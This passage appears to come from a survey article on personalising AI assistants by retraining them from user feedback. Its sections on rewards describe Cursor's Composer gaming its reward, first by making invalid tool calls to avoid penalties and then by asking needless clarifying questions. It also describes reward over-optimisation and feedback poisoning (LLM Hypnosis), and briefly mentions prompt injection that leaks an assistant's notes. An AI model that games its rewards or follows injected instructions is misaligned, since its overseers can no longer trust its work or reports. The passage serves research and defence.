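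What a model learns about a user is hardest to delete from shared weights. P-DPO trains the model itself on everybody's choices, and TAP-PER's shared weights learn from many users' histories. Deleting Ben's prefix would leave whatever the shared weights had learned from him. The sure way to remove it is to retrain them without his data. "Machine unlearning" methods try to get a similar result with less computation, but it is difficult to show that they have removed everything. A safer design would train the shared weights only on data from people who agreed to it, then freeze them and keep everything learned later in each user's own file.

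Adapters can also leak information about their training data. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) tested 15 membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a particular text was in the training data. Five of them compare the adapted model with the original, which is often public. Attacks reached an AUC of 0.775, meaning they would rank a text from the training data above one from outside it 77.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Such an attack could do harm by confirming that someone discussed a certain illness, although it doesn't recover unknown text. The attacker needs access to the adapted model, so a service should encrypt personal adapters and never load one user's adapter for another. Text memories can leak too, for instance if hidden instructions in a document get the assistant to reveal its notes.

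Training on the user's own device would keep the data from the company, but the model's size makes this difficult. An 8-billion-weight model takes 16 GB at 16 bits per weight and 4 GB even at 4 bits, and training needs extra memory for intermediate results. A phone could more easily hold text memories and send only the relevant lines with each request. Gwern is sceptical of local models because most people don't want to maintain a server, and home computers are open to theft and depend on internet connections that often fail. He would rather use tamper-proof cloud servers that users reach through encrypted connections and can check for themselves.

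### What companies offer, and what some are attempting

In late 2026, most personalisation in widely used assistants relies on context and memory. According to Hornstein, in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*, ChatGPT remembers details about its users and what they look up, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, takes notes on users' preferences and feedback. The startup, First Person Labs, believes models can become more personal than this.

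Engram, another startup, wants to put what a model learns into its weights. Its founders, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, describe the plan in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Memory and Continual Learning*. Engram trains a model for each team within a workspace, mostly with adapters, and updates it from the team's documents and conversations. Biderman says it could do the same for individuals, but that teams have more information and collect it in a more disciplined way. In its launch announcement, carried by VCAonline, Engram also focuses on organisations and promises that companies will own the intelligence they build.

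Biderman says that a trained model can answer some questions in 100 tokens where the best general models would use 100,000, because it doesn't have to search and reread documents. He offers this as an example and gives no test results. He also acknowledges that Engram needs access to a model's weights, which makes open models the easiest to use, and that facts that change often are hard to store in weights, so Engram's models still look some things up. It seems sensible to do the same for Ben and keep his exam dates in a note, even if his taste in explanations ends up in an adapter.

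Gwern goes furthest, proposing a "guardian angel", a model that emulates one person's personality, values and preferences and keeps training on everything the person writes. He calls current memory features "laughably simplistic" and argues that a prompt mostly helps a model find something it has already learned. That would explain why putting 100,000 tokens of his writing in the prompt doesn't make a chatbot write like him. He also speculates that a model with one fixed identity would be harder to trick, because it would treat instructions in an email as text to read rather than commands to follow.

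The argument about prompts is somewhat persuasive for style, but Gwern himself notes that fine-tuning on a fact often works less well than putting the same fact in the prompt. He proposes having the model write paraphrases, questions and commentary about the person's data and training on those as well. He estimates that constant training would cost at least three times as much as ordinary use, and suggests designing for a price above $1,000 a month.

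Gwern planned to start in the summer of 2026 with a model of fewer than 100 billion weights and about 1 GB of his own writing. He would consider the result promising if the model could turn a one-sentence topic into an essay he would publish without heavy revision. Few people have written nearly that much, so for everyone else he proposes that the model ask them questions and learn from their answers.

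## Updating the model from each interaction

Wherever the tutoring service stores what it knows about Ben, it has to keep learning from him. Each time he uses the assistant, the system goes through the same loop:

1. Choose a response to his request.
2. Observe his reaction.
3. Assign credit, which means working out what in the response caused the reaction.
4. Update the stored text, vector, adapter or shared weights.
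5. Repeat with the updated system.

### Why each step is difficult

To learn what Ben likes, the system sometimes has to show him something other than its best guess, because it gets feedback only on what it shows him. Trying uncertain options to learn about them is called exploration. It can leave Ben with an unhelpful answer, perhaps the night before an exam.

Ben also gives few reactions. He picks full solutions in 88% of comparisons, so his preference becomes clear after only a few. If he picked them only 60% of the time, it would take about 90 comparisons to bring the margin of error down to 10 points, the gap between 60% and an even split. Some reactions come late or not at all. If Ben closes the window, he may have understood the answer or given up.

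*OpenClaw-RL* (2026), which describes a system for training agents while people use them, separates evaluative signals, which show how good a response was, from directive signals, which show what to change. A thumbs-down on a long answer is evaluative and doesn't show which part the user disliked. Evaluative signals are more common, but a directive message such as "you skipped a step" can guide training token by token.

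Assigning credit gets harder as tasks get longer. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, one run of the company's coding model can span hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the model tries once to use a tool that doesn't exist and then makes hundreds of valid calls, the mistake hardly affects the final reward. To address this, Cursor inserts a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model to respond there without the hint as it would with it.

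By the time the system updates, some of its data may be out of date. Data is on-policy if it comes from the version of the model being trained, and off-policy if it comes from an older version or another model. Once the tutor has stopped praising faulty proofs, old complaints about that praise are little help in improving its corrections. Updating often keeps the data fresh, but training must not make the user wait. *OpenClaw-RL* trains on a separate server while the agent keeps working, and *Sleep-Time Training* (2026) collects a personal agent's interactions during the day and updates its weights between sessions.

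### Choosing a style without changing the weights

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) studies a tutor that can answer in six styles: rigorous proofs, worked examples, guiding questions, intuition and analogies, a short cheat sheet, and patient step-by-step coaching. Each style is a fixed set of instructions in the prompt. For every question, the system shows answers in two styles and the student picks one. This is a form of dueling bandit, a problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses two options and finds out only which one won.

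The researchers score the learner by its regret. If U is the value of an answer to this student on a scale where the best style has a value of 1, the strong regret of one round is

r = 2 × U(best style) − U(first style shown) − U(second style shown).

Suppose that for Ben's question about integrals, worked examples have a value of 1.0, coaching and the cheat sheet 0.9 each, intuition 0.8, proofs 0.7 and guiding questions 0.6. If the system shows him coaching and guiding questions, the regret is

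r = 2 × 1.0 − 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.5.

On the study's scale, Ben would pick the coaching answer about 92% of the time. His choice doesn't reduce the regret, because the measure counts both answers he had to read. A system with a perfect model of his tastes would still have to show two different styles, so the lowest possible regret here is 2 − 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1. This pair's regret was higher than the 0.37 that random pairs would average.

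The researchers' method, CODuel, starts each new student with a prior, a set of expectations learned from earlier students. Suppose 70% of earlier students were like Ana and 30% like Ben, and each picks their favourite 88% of the time. A new student then picks a full solution over a hint. The probability that this student is like Ben rises from 0.30 to

0.30 × 0.88 / (0.30 × 0.88 + 0.70 × 0.12) = 0.76,

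and a second choice of the same kind raises it to 0.96. The system can then also use what it knows about how students like Ben feel about the other four styles, which the new student hasn't compared yet.

CODuel describes each student with seven numbers. Six measure how much the student likes each style, and the seventh measures how closely the student's choices follow another model's ratings of which style suits the question. CODuel's prior always leaves some probability for students unlike any seen before, and CODuel uses the prior only while it has been predicting past students' choices better than learning each student from scratch. In a simulation where users had nothing in common, using the prior without this check made the regret in excess of the lowest possible level 13% higher than learning from scratch did. With the check, the prior did no detectable harm.

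Puech and colleagues tested the method on three groups of 350 student sessions, each with 24 questions. The table shows how much of the excess regret of random pairs each method removed. Excess regret is regret above the lowest possible level.

| Method | Eight written profiles | Mixed traits | Mixed traits and quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pair for everyone | 5% | 17% | 22% |
| Learning each student from scratch | 30% | 27% | 28% |
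| Best competing method | 33% | 38% | 38% |
| CODuel | 48% | 44% | 46% |
| Per-user oracle | 85% | 81% | 82% |

For the written profiles, average regret per question was therefore about 0.37 with random pairs and 0.24 with CODuel, and the lowest possible was 0.09. The oracle uses the best seven-number description of each student, chosen with hindsight, from the first question. CODuel achieved 54% to 57% of the oracle's reduction in regret. Compared with learning from scratch, CODuel had about 15% less excess regret in the first quarter of the sessions and 27% to 31% less in the last.

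Deliberate exploration contributed little. CODuel can show a worse pair of styles now if the student's choice is expected to improve later rounds, but in development tests this lowered excess regret by only 0.5%, which could be chance. One likely reason is that every round already compares two styles, so the system learns something even when it shows the two it rates highest.

All the students were simulated. GPT-6 Luna read a student's profile and chose between the answers. To check its choices, two of the researchers judged the same 204 comparisons without seeing them. Luna agreed with one researcher 74.0% of the time and with the other 73.0%, while the two agreed with each other 69.6% of the time. Luna's average agreement with the researchers was 3.9 percentage points higher than their agreement with each other, but the 95% interval ran from −2.5 to 10.0, so the difference may be due to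 chance. The researchers were also guessing what a simulated student would like, so the check shows only that Luna interprets profiles much as they do.

Luna matched real voters worst of the judges in Han and Kim's comparison, partly because it favoured one company's models. That bias shouldn't matter here, because the same model wrote all the answers. CODuel also came first when a judge from another company replaced Luna. A larger concern is that real students may not want to read two answers to every question, and the style they prefer may not teach them the most.

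### Training on the user's next message

A user's next message often explains what was wrong with a language model's answer. The model can usually use that explanation to write a better reply, but the lesson is lost when the conversation ends. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) developed Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which trains the lesson into the model's weights.

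The model answers a request as usual and the user replies. The system then gives the model the original request again, along with the user's reply, and calculates how probable each token of the old answer would have been with that information. The training signal for token i is

A_i = log [π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i)],

where x is the conversation up to the request, y_i is the token, y_<i is the part of the answer before it, o is the user's next message, and π is the probability that the model gives the token. Training makes tokens with a positive A_i more likely and tokens with a negative A_i less likely. The system treats the probabilities calculated with the user's message as a fixed target during each update.

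In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the comma after YES had a probability of 0.60 when the model wrote it, and 0.05 when the model rescores the answer with the complaint added to its context. The comma's signal is log(0.05/0.60) = −2.5, so training strongly discourages it. If the probability of YES rises from 0.80 to 0.88, its signal is +0.1 and training leaves it almost unchanged. Nobody has to mark which words were unwanted.

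This takes one extra scoring pass and needs no reward model, rating or second answer. Irrelevant messages also seem to have little effect. When a user asked for an email and then for the product of two numbers, the signals were close to zero throughout the email. When a user asked for a more formal version, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got strongly negative signals. These examples are illustrative and don't show how often a message produces the wrong signals.

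#### Results from real conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on about 14,000 real conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat in which users gave some sign of satisfaction or dissatisfaction. They also trained one model on the same number of randomly chosen WildChat conversations. The figures below are benchmark scores out of 100 for the two Qwen models.

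| Benchmark | 8B, before | 8B, selected logs | 8B, random logs | 4B, before | 4B, selected logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 | 37.9 | 46.1 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
| ArenaHard, maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 | 58.1 | 58.0 |

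After training on the selected conversations, the only clear decline was in the smaller model's maths and coding score, which fell from 9.0 to 7.8. The larger model lost 0.6 points in the same category after training on random conversations. The two Olmo models improved slightly or stayed the same. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that SDPO works best when a model understands well what a follow-up message implies, which would explain the smaller model's mixed results.

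These conversations were off-policy, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers. Training the 4B model to imitate those answers cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the gains did not come from copying them. A further test could train the model on follow-up messages shuffled between conversations, to show how much of the improvement depends on what each user said.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, separately tested SDPO with simulated feedback and got weaker results. The average score rose from 49.2 to 49.6 for Qwen3-8B but fell from 49.8 to 48.7 for Ministral3-14B. They tested SDPO as a competitor to their own method, but the results are still a reason not to expect gains with every model.

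Their explanation is that one message can contain several lessons. Suppose Ben writes, "Step 3 is wrong, and could you use an example from physics? Also, what is a limit?" Every student needs step 3 to be right, only some want physics, and the last question isn't feedback on the answer. Li and colleagues therefore split each message into parts. One adapter learns the corrections that any good answer would need. A second adapter learns when an optional refinement applies, and otherwise leaves the answer alone. With Ministral3-14B, the two adapters scored 53.2, compared with 51.1 for a single adapter that learned both kinds of lesson.

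In the real conversations studied, only about 19% of the parts were necessary corrections, 43% were optional refinements, and 38% contained nothing a model could reliably learn. This fits the earlier finding that training on complaints can make a model give longer answers to people who never asked for them.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also keeps lessons personal, by tying them to a short persona that a language model writes from each user's history. The same model rewrites answers that the user corrected. The method discards any rewrite that a reward model rates below the original, and trains one shared model to prefer the remaining rewrites to the original answers when given that persona. Ben's request for physics examples can then affect answers to people with similar personas without becoming the default for everyone.

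#### Results from simulated users

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested personalisation only with simulated users. In one experiment, Qwen3-4B summarised posts for a user who liked concise, casual answers suitable for beginners. The judge preferred the updated model's answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions and more than 95% after 200. The updated model also did as well as, and sometimes better than, the original model when the original was given the user's preferences in its prompt.

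The conditions were very favourable, since the simulated user commented on the style of every answer and on nothing else. Qwen3-8B also played both the user and the judge, with the same profile each time and instructions to ignore factual correctness. Real users react far less often. Fifty reactions would take more than 600 messages at the rate in the Google study of coding assistants, which was about 8% of messages. If Ben can say what he likes, a line in his profile will work sooner.

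The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on three preferences in sequence, such as leaving out filler praise, with 500 interactions for each. Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as both the user and the judge. The model kept the earlier preferences as it learned the later ones, but all three were compatible, so it never had to drop one.

In another experiment, the simulated user's preference reversed after 250 interactions, for example from concise and casual to detailed and professional. The 4B model soon reversed its behaviour too. This is encouraging, but the simulated user complained as soon as the old style became wrong, and a real user might stop using the assistant instead.

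### When preferences change

A system that counts all past choices equally adapts slowly. If Ben has picked full solutions 40 times and then starts to want hints, he has to pick hints more than 40 times before they outweigh full solutions. If the system reduces the weight of every past choice by 10% each time he makes a new one, hints outweigh full solutions after 7 choices. But however long Ben uses the assistant, this system's estimate will be only about as precise as one based on his last 19 choices, counted equally.

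Discounting old data is also the wrong way to handle a change that repeats. Ben wants hints before every exam, so a system that only discounts old data would be late to learn this and would then have to unlearn it after the exam. If a note listed his exam dates, the system could learn a separate preference for those weeks. CODuel doesn't address this problem because it assumes that each student's tastes stay the same during a session.

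Asking users what they want helps mainly at the start. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) compared agents that asked for clarification before acting with agents that learned from corrections afterwards. Asking first prevented many early mistakes. But when users' preferences changed, the agents that could only ask beforehand rarely did, because their old information still seemed clear. Corrections replaced the outdated information even when the agent had been confident. A tutoring assistant therefore needs both clarifying questions and corrections, and should make it easy for Ben to object at any time.

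### Products that retrain on live interactions

The most detailed public accounts of frequent retraining come from Cursor, a programming tool that became Grok Build in November 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). All the results below are the company's own and concern models that every user shares.

Cursor's Tab model suggests the next change to a programmer's code and handles over 400 million requests a day. The simplified version of its reward in Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, is 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

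0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model gains by making a suggestion only when the chance is above 25%. The mathematics behind the training assumes that the data comes from the current model, so Cursor releases each new version to users to collect the next batch. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions per request as before but saw fewer they didn't want.

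Cursor can update Composer, its model for longer programming tasks, every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the weights and runs a set of tests before release. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses were 10.3% faster. Cursor gives no confidence intervals for these figures.

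Jackson and colleagues say the signal is noisy even with fresh data, and needs large batches. That is a serious obstacle to doing the same for one person like Ben, who will never produce billions of tokens. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations or kinds of work, which would have much more data than an individual.

Composer also learned to reward hack, meaning it found ways to earn reward without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid tool call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

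In another case, part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, and the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad one −1 and a question 0. An edit with a 40% chance of success earns −0.2 on average, so asking scores higher, even when the request is clear. Cursor noticed that the share of responses with edits was falling and changed the reward.

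The company argues that reward hacking is less likely to succeed in a live product, because real users notice when a model doesn't help them. That is true only if their dissatisfaction lowers the reward. In both of these cases, the reward did not reflect the problem, and in the second, separate monitoring revealed it.

Tencent's CodeBuddy learns from the code that programmers end up with. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) record the code before and after the cursor when the model makes a suggestion, then wait until the programmer moves on. They treat the code that is now between those two sections as the answer the model should have given. Another language model shortens it to a suitable length, and further checks remove faulty code and private information. The model can then learn from a complete correct answer, which a rejection alone doesn't provide.

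Over five months, the share of suggestions that Tencent Cloud's developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among users outside the company, it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%. The internal figures compare different months, so changes in the users or their work could account for part of the increase. Dong and colleagues had to limit the number of examples in which the right response was to suggest nothing, because too many made the model reluctant to suggest anything. The final code can be a poor target if the programmer settled for a quick fix.

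Both companies expect longer tasks to make learning harder. Composer's users usually respond to an edit within an hour, but an agent that works in the background may not get a reaction for several hours. Jackson and colleagues expect this feedback to be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a finished result. Dong and colleagues point out that when a project lasts days or weeks, it is hard to tell which of the agent's many suggestions led to the final code.

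## When the updates teach the wrong lessons

A deployed model that trains on its own work needs a way to decide which attempts are worth copying. Nobody checks most of those attempts, so the decision rests on users' reactions or the model's own judgement, and both are sometimes wrong. A wrong lesson also changes the attempts the model learns from next.

### How a small error grows

Suppose the tutoring service retrains its model every night on the answers that students approved. At first, 60% of answers are correct, 38% are obviously bad, and 2% are wrong but clear and confident. Students approve 60% of the correct answers (some are hard to follow), none of the obviously bad ones, and 90% of the confident mistakes. Only about 5% of the answers the model trains on the first night are wrong.

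If the next day's answers have the same mix as those lessons, 95% of them will be correct and the update will look successful. But the ratio of confident mistakes to correct answers grows by a factor of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 every night.

| Nights of training | 0 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60% | 95% | 80% | 44% | 9% |

This calculation assumes that the model copies the mix of lessons exactly, that students' approval rates never change, and that nothing else enters the training data. A real model would change less neatly, and some students would eventually notice the mistakes. The result also depends on students approving confident mistakes more often than correct answers. If they instead approved 90% of correct answers and 10% of all wrong ones, the share of correct answers would rise to 93% after one night and 99% after two. So random errors in judging mostly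 slow learning down, but a consistent preference for one kind of mistake makes that mistake more common.

### A test with 127 simulated deployments

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) ran 127 simulated deployments of up to a year. Each used a small Qwen3 model with 0.6 or 1.7 billion weights and trained only an adapter. Every day the model attempted 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. Every night the system trained the adapter on the attempts that a judge had accepted, and replayed the 150 most recent training examples.

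In most of the experiments, the smaller model shopped in WebShop, a simulated online store. Its score, from 0 to 100, measured how closely its purchases matched the requests, averaged over 50 requests it never trained on. The score started at about 13. The table shows the average score after 14 days for each of the five ways of choosing lessons.

| Judge | What the judge uses | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
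| True outcome | The store's own score for the purchase | 63.2 |
| Stated verdict | The type of reaction, read without error | 41.6 |
| Self-review | The model's review of its own attempt | 27.0 |
| Self-review with feedback | The same review plus the user's words | 23.1 |
| Separate reader | The request and the user's reaction | 39.7, 22.5 and 45.1 (three versions, in later experiments) |

Without any training, the score was 14.2.

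Under self-review, the model improved quickly and then lost most of what it had gained. Its average score was 55 on day 7 and 27 on day 14. In five runs of self-review with feedback that each lasted a year, the average peaked at 52 around day 6, was back at 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5. A single year-long run on true outcomes ended at 61. Kongsilp also tried four adapter designs, two of which froze old adapters and added new ones, but scores fell with all four designs.

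The skill at stake was simply making a purchase. The model bought something on only 19% of the test requests at the start and on 99% after 14 days of training on true outcomes, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. In the runs that collapsed, the model had almost stopped buying.

The separate reader is a satisfaction estimator, a second small model kept frozen so the shopping model can't change how it is graded. The first version worked fairly well with users who reacted plainly. The second version had more realistic users, some of whom thanked the assistant politely and gave up. Three of its five runs fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. Each had learned that night from at least one, and at most three, of these polite give-ups. In one of them, the model had bought nothing and the shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!"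 before leaving, but the estimator still gave it the top score.

The third version first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and discards it if not. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, and the fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up. The other four fell to 36–44 on day 30 and 9–22 on day 60, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures.

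Those runs had about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 for runs that used true outcomes. Too few lessons may be the cause, but runs with the first reader had even fewer and mostly kept their gains for 14 days. Limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day would help test whether the number of lessons matters.

The last experiment used τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which the simulated customer can't see whether the agent made the right change in the company's database. Customers sincerely thanked the agent for work it had got wrong. The third reader interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. After 30 days of updates, the larger model's success rate had fallen from 23% to 4%. A better reader would not have helped, because the customers didn't know whether the agent had succeeded.

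Across 97 of the 14-day shopping runs, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons usually had lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). This correlation overstates the harm done by learning from failures, because a model that has already collapsed can produce only failures to learn from. Much of the correlation also comes from differences between judges. It was −0.61 without the true-outcome runs, and weak among self-review runs alone.

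The first night gives a cleaner comparison because every run started at about the same level. Seven of the 20 shopping runs with a separate reader learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended between 0 and 3. Only one of the other 13, a run that had never learned anything, ended below 28.

These results come from very small models, simulated users and mostly three to five runs per condition. Larger models may judge their own work better. The third reader's labelling guide included an example almost identical to a case where the model gave up and the second reader misjudged it, so the third reader's success with the same simulated shoppers is not an independent test. In the store, the model got a second try at failed tasks under every judge except the true outcome, so comparisons with the true outcome reflect both the change of judge and the extra try.

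### Training too hard on a score

A rise followed by a fall is also typical of models that train hard on an imperfect score, a pattern researchers call reward over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to measure it carefully. Human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised a language model against the smaller ones, and tracked both scores. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

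They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which is the average of log(π/π₀) over the new model's responses, where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the new and original models give to a response. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, picking the best of n candidate responses changed the true score by

R = d(α − βd),

and reinforcement learning changed it by R = d(α − β log d). Here α is how much true quality the optimisation gains at first, and β is how quickly the score's flaws take it away. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the first curve peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 candidates. At d = 4 the whole gain is gone.

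Picking the highest score favours good responses, but it also favours responses that the score overrates. If the overrating is random, true quality still rises, but by less than the score. When quality and error vary equally, about half of the apparent gain is real. Quality can fall only if the errors are worst among the responses that optimisation favours. For example, a reward model may have learned from ordinary answers that slightly longer is better, and then give its highest scores to very long ones. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error that adds the same amount to every score does no harm.

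*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose reward rose during training while its accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. The model went from right to wrong on 141 examples and from wrong to right on 4. Its answers also became 86 words longer on average and cited more sources, so they probably looked more convincing.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder case in production at Meta, which was improving a chatbot for social conversation. The chatbot's twelfth version had a win rate of 70.7% according to a reward model trained on user traffic, but only 43.7% according to one trained on internal traffic. In the A/B test, a measure of how much active users engaged with the chatbot fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a large gap between the two reward models as a warning and keeps win rates below 65%. Engagement rose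 again in later versions. However, a single failure is weak evidence for the 65% limit, and more engagement does not necessarily mean that users got what they wanted.

How hard a team can safely optimise depends on how much preference data the score is built on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived the rule that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

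√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds about log M, more optimisation is useless or harmful. The rule closely fitted tests with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, although a reward model again replaced people. Logarithms grow very slowly, so doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons allow would take roughly a trillion. A student who has made 40 choices therefore supports only gentle optimisation of a score trained on those choices alone.

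Dropping the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found much the same curve in methods that train directly on preferences. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows the decline, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that each round helps less than the one before.

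A team can also try to predict the gain before training. In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) estimate two numbers, A and B, from items that several people have rated, and predict a gain of A√K + BK. If B is negative, the gain is predicted to start levelling off. The method covers only small changes, and in a test with real adapter training the gain was about half the idealised figure.

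### Forgetting

A model can forget skills even when every example it trains on is correct. In Kongsilp's customer-service experiment, the larger model's overall success rate fell from 23% to 13% when it trained only on conversations that had truly succeeded. Almost three quarters of those conversations were about airlines. The model's success rate rose from 28% to 35% on airline tasks but fell from 32% to 10% on telecom tasks, which it never trained on.

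Small, narrow updates can severely damage a model's existing knowledge. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time. Its score on a separate set of factual questions fell by 89% with full fine-tuning and 71% with LoRA. SDPO's benchmark scores stayed mostly stable, but they came from a short run on varied conversations, which is an easier case.

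How far a model moves from its original behaviour is a useful warning sign of forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that the KL divergence between the original and updated models, measured on the new task, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among language models. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than fine-tuning on other people's answers, because it only makes some of the model's existing responses more likely. But *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting, which would explain about 27% of the variation.

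Training a model on its own successes creates another problem, because the model's current abilities determine which examples it trains on. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, collected the successful solutions from a reinforcement learning run and trained new copies of the model on them, either in the original order or shuffled. In a coding test with Llama 3.2 3B, the copy trained in the original order ended 12.4 percentage points below its own best results on average, compared with 4.3 points for the shuffled copy. A deployed model can't mix in future examples that don't exist yet, so it needs another remedy.

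| Remedy | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Mixes old examples into each update | Storage, extra training and slower learning |
| Limiting drift | Penalises changes to the original model's responses | Extra computation, and less learning if the penalty is too strong |
| Small adapters | Train a few added weights and freeze the rest | Less capacity to learn |
| Sparse updates | Change only the weights most specific to the new material | A model with special memory layers |

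When Shen, Milani and colleagues added replay to training in the original order, it reduced forgetting in all six tests, but final accuracy rose in three and fell in three. *Replay on Demand* (2026) found that maximum replay retained slightly more than a selective method but took about twice as many training tokens. Replay can also use generated examples. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a tiny model that generated its own practice examples forgot none of four simple tasks. But replay also preserves bad lessons. One of Kongsilp's collapsed runs replayed its bad lessons for 60 days and stayed at zero.

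A penalty on drift works well with replay. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that the combination greatly reduced forgetting without making the model worse at the new task, including with LoRA. In *From Weights to Features* (2026), penalising changes to important weights preserved Llama 3.1 8B's old skills, but the model learned less than with any other method. A drift penalty is also a weak defence against over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that it had the same effect on the true score as stopping training early.

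Evidence is mixed on whether adapters reduce forgetting. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), models trained on programming scored 0.509 on tests of earlier abilities with LoRA adapters and 0.414 with full fine-tuning. LoRA also forgot less in *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), but its final average accuracy was lower, at 59.5% compared with 64.5%. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), LoRA forgot more when models learned six tasks in a row to similar accuracy, and the smallest adapters forgot the most. An adapter therefore doesn't reliably prevent forgetting while it is in use, but it leaves the original weights intact, so the team can delete it and have the old model back.

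Sparse updates did best in the trivia test, where the score on other questions fell by only 11%. The model has a large table of memory slots, and training changes only the 500 or so that the model uses heavily for a new fact and rarely for ordinary text. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the method on a small Qwen model. It improved the model's results on medical exam questions by 2.5 percentage points and changed two measures of forgetting by only about one point. With LoRA and full fine-tuning, the model learned more but also forgot more.

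For a personal tutor, replay is probably the easiest method to try first, since it needs no special model and works with adapters. The stored examples should cover subjects the student hasn't asked about lately, and someone should check them before they are reused.

### Malicious feedback

When everyone's ratings train the same weights, one person's ratings can change the answers that other people get. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that an attacker can do this just by writing prompts and rating the responses. With a few hundred interactions, they made a model state false facts about an invented animal, spread fake financial news and write insecure code.

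In the experiments with the invented animal, 10% of the 2,000 training examples were malicious, a far larger share than one user of a popular product would contribute. However, Hillel and colleagues cite research suggesting that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share. If so, honest ratings from millions of other users would give little protection.

Ordinary tests may also miss the damage. When the researchers put false examples directly into the training data, the model chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice trials, but its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) likewise found that a reward model's evaluation scores did little to reveal poisoned training data.

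The most direct defence is isolation. If Ben's ratings train only Ben's adapter, a malicious user can spoil only their own assistant. But the service then can't use what it learns from one student to help another. Isolation is also incomplete if everyone's data still trains some shared weights, as in TAP-PER.

Rate limits make an attack harder. If an attacker needs 200 ratings in one update and the service counts at most five from each account, the attack takes 40 accounts. A patient attacker could instead use one account over 40 updates, so the limit should also cover a longer period. A coordinated group can stay within both limits, which is why a service should also look for many accounts that suddenly reward the same unusual claim.

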